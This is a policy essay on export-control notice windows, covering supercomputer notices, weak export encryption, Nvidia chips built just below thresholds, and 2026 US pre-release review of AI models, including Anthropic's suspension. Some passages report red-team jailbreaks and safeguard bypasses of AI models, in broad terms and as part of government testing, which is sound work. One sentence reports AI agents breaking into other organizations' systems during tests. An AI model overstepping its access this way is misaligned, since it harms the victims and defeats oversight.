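| What an objection does | The exporter must apply for a license | The exporter must apply for a license | The exporter must apply for a license |
| Notices | 938 by March 1999 | No published total | No published total |
| Objections | 101 | No published total | No published total |

### Ten days to object to a computer

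In 1996 the government began letting American companies sell fairly fast computers to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India without a license. The companies had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In 1997 several machines went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a Chinese military user.

Congress responded by requiring notice of these sales. The rule covered computers that could perform between 2,000 and 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Faster computers still needed a license, and so did any computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a known military user. The Commerce Department had to send each notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency within 24 hours, according to the rule's text as reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Any of the five agencies could object in writing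 within 10 days, and the company could ship if none did.

Ten days is a short time to investigate a foreign buyer. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up procedures that would let the Pentagon object in time (*50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Export Controls* (1999) found that, in the first 13 months, agencies let 828 of the 938 proposed sales go ahead and objected to 101. The other nine notices were incomplete. The objection rate, about one notice in nine, was much higher than the rate of second requests for mergers. Agencies objected to 21 of the 39 notices for India, mainly because of sanctions after its nuclear tests in May 1998, but to only 3 of the 94 for Russia.

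An objection usually stopped a sale, although it did not formally prohibit one. Of the 101 license applications that followed objections, the Commerce Department approved 16, all with conditions, and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision because the exporter either asked it to or did not supply more information within 30 days. A licensing officer told GAO that very few of these were resubmitted. A count of denials would therefore miss most of the rule's effect.

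The notices also gave the government facts that exporters lacked. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had already received American computers without a license, including Chinese telecommunications companies and universities. GAO took this as a sign that the notices were identifying suspect buyers. The Commerce Department replied that the nine were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Both points are fair, but the department's figure is a poor measure of the value of stopping nine sales, which depends on who the buyers were.

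Officials knew much less about what happened after a computer shipped. Congress required them to check each computer in its new location, but by GAO's count they had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in the first year, and one of the 191 in China. An unfinished check elsewhere had found two machines that a distributor appeared to have sold to a military user. A company could have described a buyer falsely in its notice with little chance that officials would visit the buyer.

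The limit soon became outdated. The notice level rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000 and had reached 85,000 by March 2001, more than 40 times the original figure. The filing requirement ended on March 20, 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

### Weak encryption for foreign customers

For much of the 1990s, encryption companies sold a strong product at home and a weak one abroad. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, but from 1992 it quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans 128-bit keys and gave most foreign users 40-bit ones. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France,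 broke a connection protected by the export version in eight days, using spare computing time on ordinary workstations.

Lotus, which sold the office program Notes, found a more elaborate compromise. Its export version had a 64-bit key, but it encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the National Security Agency could read them. The agency then had to guess only the other 40, while anyone else had to guess all 64. Lotus chose this design because officials wanted to be able to break the encryption and customers did not want anyone else to.

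In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which by then controlled most encryption exports, began letting companies sell retail products abroad with keys of any length after one technical review. Browser makers soon offered 128-bit encryption worldwide. Some exporters still had to submit details and wait 30 days. Products with keys of 56 bits or fewer still faced lighter rules, but hardly any companies kept selling weak encryption to avoid the review.

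After the rules changed, companies still had to notify and wait, but they could expect to sell strong encryption afterward, and the weak versions disappeared. This is some of the best evidence available on what drives product design under these rules. Demand for weak products would probably have fallen anyway, because customers had begun to shop and bank online and foreign competitors were selling strong encryption. But the timing closely matches the rule change, and there is no evidence that the wait alone would have kept companies selling weak versions.

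The weaker export versions remained a security risk long after companies stopped selling them. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-strength keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. This exposed Americans too, although the weak keys had been meant for other countries.

### Two conditions, and chips that met only one

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022. They were easy to design around because a data center chip needed a license for China only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could do 312 trillion operations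 a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia replaced the A100 in China with the A800, which had the same processing score but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The following year it replaced the much faster H100, whose connection ran at 900, with the H800. The H800 had a slower connection but kept the H100's processing score of more than 15,000, over three times the limit. The slower connection mattered mainly when thousands of chips worked together on one model, and good engineers could make up some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

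In October 2023 the bureau stopped considering connection speed and required a license for any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. Chips with a lower score could also need one if they had a high *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The bureau added this second test to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips.

### Twenty-five days for the chips just below

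The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), created the 25-day notice exception for chips, called Notified Advanced Computing. The exception covered data center chips just below the new limits, as well as chips that exceeded the limits but were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as powerful gaming cards.

The notice must include the chip's processing score, its performance density, and a data sheet showing how the company designs and markets it. One notice can cover several shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value, which the exporter may base on estimated future sales. But each notice can name only one end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. This works for a company selling thousands of chips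 to a single cloud provider, but not for a company selling gaming cards through shops.

The band for data center chips began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the chip was dense enough. Nvidia's next products for China fell just below the band.

| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Chip's figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 | 33% |
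| H800 (2023) | Connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 | 33% |
| H20 (2024) | Score of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1% |
| L20 (2024) | Density of 3.2, for scores of 1,600 or more | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 (2024) | Score of 1,600 | 1,544 | 4% |
| RTX 4090 D gaming card (2023) | Score of 4,800 | 4,707 | 2% |

The last four are probably not a coincidence. They resemble the merger prices that cluster just below the filing threshold, except that a chip's specifications are public, which leaves less room to dispute the true figures.

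Nvidia preserved as much of the H20's value as it could through features that the bureau did not restrict. The chip had less than a sixth of the H100's processing score but could read its own memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. The low processing score made the H20 poor for training new models, but it was very good for running them because memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can produce text.

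In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned companies against redesigning chips around a limit, saying, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the H20 stayed on sale without a license for more than a year.

### A license requirement by letter

On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia by letter that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, neither of which counted toward the published limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could no longer sell. A few months later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted.

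Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because the regulations require a license when the bureau has informed an exporter that it needs one. The bureau must connect the requirement to a risk named in the regulations, such as military use or work on supercomputers. It does not have to publish the letter, ask for comments or give the company time to prepare. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. The company can apply for the license, but it cannot export the product until officials grant it.

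The bureau had the same power over computers. After the 10-day notices ended, it issued guidance telling exporters that they would still need a license if it informed them individually that a machine would be used in work on weapons of mass destruction or missiles. So even when a notice window has closed or a product falls below every published limit, officials can still require a license by sending the company a letter.

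Nvidia had learned this in August 2022, when a letter barred it from selling the A100 and H100 to China without a license. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. AMD, its main American competitor, received a similar letter, and six weeks later the bureau published the October 2022 limits for everyone. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the department had sent a letter ordering TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, to stop supplying certain chips to Chinese customers. Broader rules for chip factories followed in January. In June 2026 the department also sent such a letter to Anthropic, which develops AI models.

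A letter is useful as a quick, temporary rule because officials can stop a sale while they work out how to describe the problem in general terms. But companies cannot tell in advance which products are safe to build. This uncertainty may partly help the government, since a company that fears a letter has less reason to design right up to a published limit. The H20 suggests that this fear was too weak to stop Nvidia from doing so, even though the company had already received one letter and heard a public threat of more.

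### The rule in late 2026

American chips still need a license for China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security no longer assumes that it should refuse every application. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are far above the old ones, and officials seem to have set them to fit products already on the market. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

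The January rule also makes it much harder to design a chip to fit the limit. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the number sold to American users. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would seem to fail both tests. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped.

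Under a license regime the government can refuse sales, but it can also approve nearly all of them, and it is hard to tell how often the bureau will refuse. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data center, and the service needed no license. But the bureau already required a license to sell the chips themselves to a Chinese company's foreign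 branch, a rule it restated in May in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and closed much of that gap. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. A data center already doing so has 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual notice and comment, according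 to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The data center rule also has a numerical limit, a combined processing score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips. An operator could try to stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's work between sites, so the bureau counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. That may be sensible compliance, but it also shows how quickly planning around a new limit begins.

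The 25-day chip notice is probably still in force, though it matters less than it did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions*, which gives instructions for filing one, was still online in August 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration changed the exception as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The government never enforced that plan, and the November rule formally rescinds it. The notice is older than the plan, so rescission should return it to something like its earlier form. The larger chips that Chinese companies most want were never eligible for the exception.

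### What the designers were avoiding

Nvidia kept the H20 below the notice band, though it could have sold China a chip about twice as powerful if it had been willing to give notice. The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimeters. A chip of the same size with a score of 4,700 would have had a density of about 5.8, just under the notice exception's limit of 5.92 for data center chips.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2023 that the company was planning products for each category in the rules, including ones that would need no advance notice. So Nvidia deliberately kept at least part of its range below the band that required notice. But the wait and the paperwork can hardly explain why it gave up so much performance. A cloud company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips can usually plan 25 days ahead, and one notice could have covered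 many shipments.

The more likely reason is that the government could respond to a notice by telling Nvidia to apply for a license. Nvidia would have had to design the chip, order the silicon and find buyers before it knew whether it needed one. A product below the band offered more certainty, although that ended with the 2025 letter. The choice of the H20 fits the earlier payoff model, in which the wait mattered much less than the risk of losing the project.

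A notice rule can work like a ban when a product, such as a gaming card, has too many buyers to name. Nvidia removed about a ninth of the processing cores from its RTX 4090 to make the Chinese version, which lowered the score from about 5,300 to 4,707. It could have given notice and asked to sell the original, but each notice can name only one end user, and a gaming card may have hundreds of thousands of buyers. That limit alone could have been reason enough to change the product, even if officials would have approved every sale.

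The computer exporters are a clearer comparison because some of them changed their products after giving notice. GAO found that when an agency objected, exporters sometimes canceled the license application and shipped a machine rated below 2,000 MTOPS instead. They had already filed and waited, so they switched to avoid the license decision rather than the burden of giving notice. GAO does not say how many did this. It also had no figures on companies that sold slower machines from the start, which would better measure the effect of notice alone. Notice did not deter every exporter, since hundreds of filings went through without an objection.

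The bureau expects companies to respond to the odds of refusal. In its January 2026 rule, it predicted 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when officials judge each case than when they start from a presumption of denial. Only the chance of approval changes, while the application form and the prohibited act stay the same. The increase is an official estimate, which the bureau could by now check against its own records.

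A company needs a numeric threshold to build a product to the limit, and it seems to do so only if it fears refusal above that threshold. Without the 2,400 threshold, Nvidia would not have known to aim for 2,368 with the H20, and if notices had always ended in approval, it would have had little reason to stay below 2,400.

Nvidia's specifications can't show whether companies are avoiding notice itself or the risk of refusal, because every chip limit since 2022 has carried that risk. The bureau could provide better evidence by publishing how many 25-day notices it receives and how many end in an instruction to apply for a license. If it cleared nearly all of them and data center chips still clustered below the notice band, that would suggest companies were avoiding notice itself. If sales in the band rose after a run of approvals, that would suggest they had feared refusal. Nvidia's planning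 documents from late 2023 would be more direct evidence, since they presumably compared the H20 with the faster chip it could have tried to sell under the notice rule.

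## AI pre-release review in 2026: a voluntary 30-day window and the powers behind it

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release and says it does not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to let any foreigner use its two newest models, and by that night nobody could use them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of its new models at the government's request.

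The order alone would be a better test of review without a veto than merger notification or foreign investment filings, because it gives officials no way to stop a release. The letter spoils that test, because every developer that has dealt with officials since June 12 has known that those officials can take a product off the market in an afternoon.

### What the order provides

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so other dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biology, would not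 qualify a model.

The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." They can also work with officials to choose those partners, which would use the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

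If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the 30 days run before the September 1 release. Officials could have the model from August 2, which is 60 days before the public does. News reports have often described the 30 days as running before public release, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* did. The 30 days are a maximum, so offering access for three days would still be consistent with the text.

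Under the clause that officials cite most, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only what officials can do under that section. The order itself gives officials no veto, but a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, including export controls.

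The voluntary review lacks many features of merger review. Developers don't have to file, face no penalty for skipping the review, and have no default outcome if the government doesn't respond. A developer that opens its model for 30 days and hears nothing gains no safe harbor and no right it could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define coverage narrowly, or if the review is too short.

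An earlier draft would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 with technology executives present, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, and CyberScoop reported that he worried about American companies' competition with China. He later signed the 30-day version without a ceremony. That day, the White House wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

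### What government testers found in 2025

Some developers had been giving governments early access to their models long before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. On May 5, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made voluntary agreements with several leading developers, according to EY. The AI Security Institute runs similar tests for the British government. Since companies take part by choice, these tests are the best available evidence of how AI developers respond to a reviewer's advice.

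In 2025 CAISI found a way past the protections on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. The method combined ordinary software flaws with a trick that misleads the AI, and it worked about half the time. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, an attacker could have used the flaws to impersonate a user under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

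Between May and August of that year, British testers examined the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails. Both institutes also tested successive versions of the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found several ways around them. Anthropic redesigned part of the system and improved particular filters. In September 2025, NIST (2025) cited both companies' accounts of security improvements they had made because of the tests.

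The testers had no veto, but the companies had their own reasons to fix these faults, such as keeping strangers from impersonating their customers. A one-day fix is therefore poor evidence that a company would delay a launch or drop a profitable feature on the same testers' advice. The companies also chose which fixes to announce.

But the testers found things that the companies had missed, partly because the companies gave them material that an outside attacker would not have. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute also wants such access because it helps governments understand the risks. A company might share less if it expected the findings to reach someone who could shut its product down.

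### Anthropic's launch and the June 12 letter

Anthropic had been dealing with officials about its most capable models for months. In April it released Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic started with 12 American companies and added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies, and that the administration then approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas.

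Trust broke down when Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that company around the start of June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut the company off without any such threat. Either way, officials were approving lists of users before the order described this as a voluntary step.

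On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public, with automatic filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to the selected partners.

Officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that the British testers had made progress towards one in a short time.

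Anthropic and the administration disagree about how the government responded. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified officials several times of the planned date and they had not objected. Days later, Anthropic said it had explicit approval. Administration officials told Axios the company had failed to "honor" the order and had known that someone might get past the safeguards.

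The difference between claiming "no objection" and claiming "explicit approval" would hardly matter for a merger, because merger rules set a default for when the regulator doesn't respond. Nobody had written such a default for AI models. The framework was not due until August 1, and the order and the launch were only a week apart, so Anthropic had no official review window to use.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, made the complaint that ended the launch. Its researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

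According to a source at Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

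This was the same kind of letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales, but it was much broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The letter departed from the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice that remote use was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground."

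Anthropic obeyed it within hours anyway. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep selling a product while it waits for a judge to rule, so a doubtful legal power may stop a release almost as well as a sound one.

### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

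Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in between, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

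In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick treated such promises as conditions. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. This arrangement resembles the mitigation agreements that foreign buyers sign, except that buyers who keep their promises also get a safe harbor.

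It is much less clear that the episode made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted to it. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought well of safeguards that the head of its department had treated as inadequate.

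Officials may have had reasons they could not publish. They may also have cared more about the earlier dispute over Mythos than about Amazon's report. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

### OpenAI's limited preview

According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI showed officials its GPT-5.6 models for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. The previews began before the letter to Anthropic and probably before Trump signed the order. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release.

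On June 26, OpenAI released the models to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. OpenAI had not expected restrictions that tight. Altman wrote in a post that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request. It did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default," because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It complied because it saw this as the best path to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that its tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

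CAISI did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* nonetheless calls the release the first of a frontier model to wait for the government's approval.

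The preview lasted 13 days. The order provides for no such wait, since its 30 days come before a release to trusted partners and OpenAI's wait came after one. OpenAI named no flaw that officials wanted it to fix when it announced the preview, so the request seems to have been meant to allow more time for testing.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

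The next day, more than ten companies went to the White House to go through the framework, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The framework applies to closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls. For now it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials gave the details only to the companies in the room. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final.

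The exemption for open-weight models does not fit the usual argument for early review, which is strongest when an act is hard to undo. Anthropic withdrew Fable in an evening, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials may have exempted open-weight models because the most capable models are closed, or because Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early limits on open ones. A developer could now avoid the review by releasing a model's weights, though that would mean giving away its most valuable product.

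Staying under the threshold is harder for an AI developer than it was for Nvidia with the H20, because the AI threshold is secret. However, the developer may ask officials whether a model in development is covered, and after several answers it might have a fair idea of where the threshold is.

The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News, or by October 13, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could end the British testing that helped produce the 2025 fixes. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had imposed the controls on Anthropic.

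In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, bring in outside auditors, and have a board committee at each company review reports on its controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding," and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start.

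The commitment addresses accidents during a developer's own testing, which the 30-day window would miss. Shortly before the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. A review that begins when a model is almost ready for partners comes too late to prevent such accidents. Better internal controls might prevent them, but under the commitment a company that neglects those controls faces mainly embarrassment.

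There seems to be no detailed public account of how officials reviewed the models that developers released from September to early December, so outsiders cannot tell how long the reviews took, whether they led to changes, or whether any developer skipped them. A lack of public disputes could mean that the process was easy or that companies privately agreed to whatever officials asked.

### Voluntary review or licensing

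In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration has built a licensing system one step at a time. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to a license, though none does alone. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that the framework is voluntary in name, but a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Four days after the letter, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

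The administration replies that companies need no permission, but its officials have been inconsistent about this. In June, one official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with the July statement that timing rests entirely with the companies.

The critics are literally right about Anthropic, which needed a license to offer Fable to foreign users from June 12 to June 30, even if a court might eventually have disagreed. Their word fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI had received no letter, and no rule prevented it from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Its position was closer to that of a foreign buyer who risks a forced sale, except that OpenAI could not file for a safe harbor. It had also just seen a competitor lose a product after telling officials about it in advance.

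OpenAI's decision makes sense if it thought a ban was fairly likely. With hindsight, agreeing to the request delayed its full release by 13 days, while Fable was offline for about 18. If every lost day did the same harm, OpenAI should have agreed only if it put the chance of a similar ban above 72 percent. But withdrawing a product customers already rely on is worse than launching it late. If a day of withdrawal did three times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold would fall to 24 percent. Two weeks after the letter, with Fable still offline, a cautious company could easily have thought the risk was that high.

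OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it had worked with government testers for years and had government contracts to protect. The order of events helps a little to distinguish these causes.

| What the companies did | When | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI fixed flaws that government testers had found | 2025 | The findings themselves |
| Anthropic let US and British officials test Fable's safeguards | Before June 9 | Earlier voluntary cooperation |
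| OpenAI began showing officials GPT-5.6 | Around late May | Earlier voluntary cooperation, perhaps with the coming order in mind |
| Anthropic took both models offline | June 12 | The letter |
| Anthropic added a filter and made new commitments | June 12–30 | The letter |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | June 26–July 9 | A government request, probably strengthened by the letter |
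| More than ten companies discussed the framework | August 4 | The order, with the letter in the background |

None of these actions is clearly an effect of the 30-day window, which had no working framework until August at the earliest. Developers shared models before the order existed, and they made their largest concessions after the letter. Anthropic had been giving officials early access for nearly two years before the letter, though the letter probably led it to offer more. OpenAI had already been showing officials the models and preparing for some kind of staggered launch, so the letter's most likely effect on OpenAI was the short list of approved customers.

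A court ruling that export controls do not cover access to AI models would help test how much developers' cooperation depends on the threat of those controls. If developers still gave officials 30 days for review and accepted limits on their launches, the critics would have overstated the role of the threat. If they continued the testing but refused the limits, the window would look much like the arrangements of 2025.

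The companies want something more predictable. OpenAI has asked for a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic went further in its statement on the night of the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets up a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

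## How far the evidence carries over to AI models

Suppose Congress made the 30-day window for AI models mandatory but gave nobody the power to stop a release. A skeptic could accept the whole record of the older laws and still expect developers to release the same models a month later. The argument goes like this:

1. Review windows in other fields changed what firms attempted.
2. They did so mainly because someone could stop the act or punish it.
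3. No law gives a court a comparable standard for judging the release of an AI model.
4. So a window with no power behind it would give officials information and lead to some fixes, but it would deter very little.

The argument is largely right about such a window. But American developers also have to consider export controls, and fixes may be more valuable for AI models than for mergers.

### Whether firms attempt less

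The skeptic's starting point is sound for mergers, because companies bought more of their competitors once small deals no longer needed notice. No other field has evidence this good.

Even the merger result may carry over poorly to AI. A company that drops one merger still has its business, but a leading AI developer that gives up its next model may fall behind permanently. In the payoff model, a firm dropped a project worth 100 when it had to give notice and a court could block the project. If the project is worth 1,000, with the other figures unchanged, the expected payoff is 251, and the firm goes ahead despite a 72 percent chance of losing the project's entire value.

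A developer in that position would probably change its model before abandoning it. It might add filters, leave out a capability or limit its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in June. Weaker versions and narrower launches are therefore better signs of deterrence in AI than canceled models, which will be rare and which outsiders may never hear about.

### Whether the power behind the window did the work

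No study has compared the same notice rule with and without a regulatory power to back it up, so the second premise rests on inference. AI releases in Europe offer some new evidence, because companies there have faced regulators who could punish them but mostly did not make them wait.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. For Britain, the figure was 7 percent. The study counts 68 such cases in all. Working from public sources, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation. They attribute nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, and the remaining three have no stated cause.

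Regulation therefore seems to explain about four in five of the delays, but most models reached both markets on time. Britain never waited for the top-ranked model on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European programmers could build on the model from the first day.

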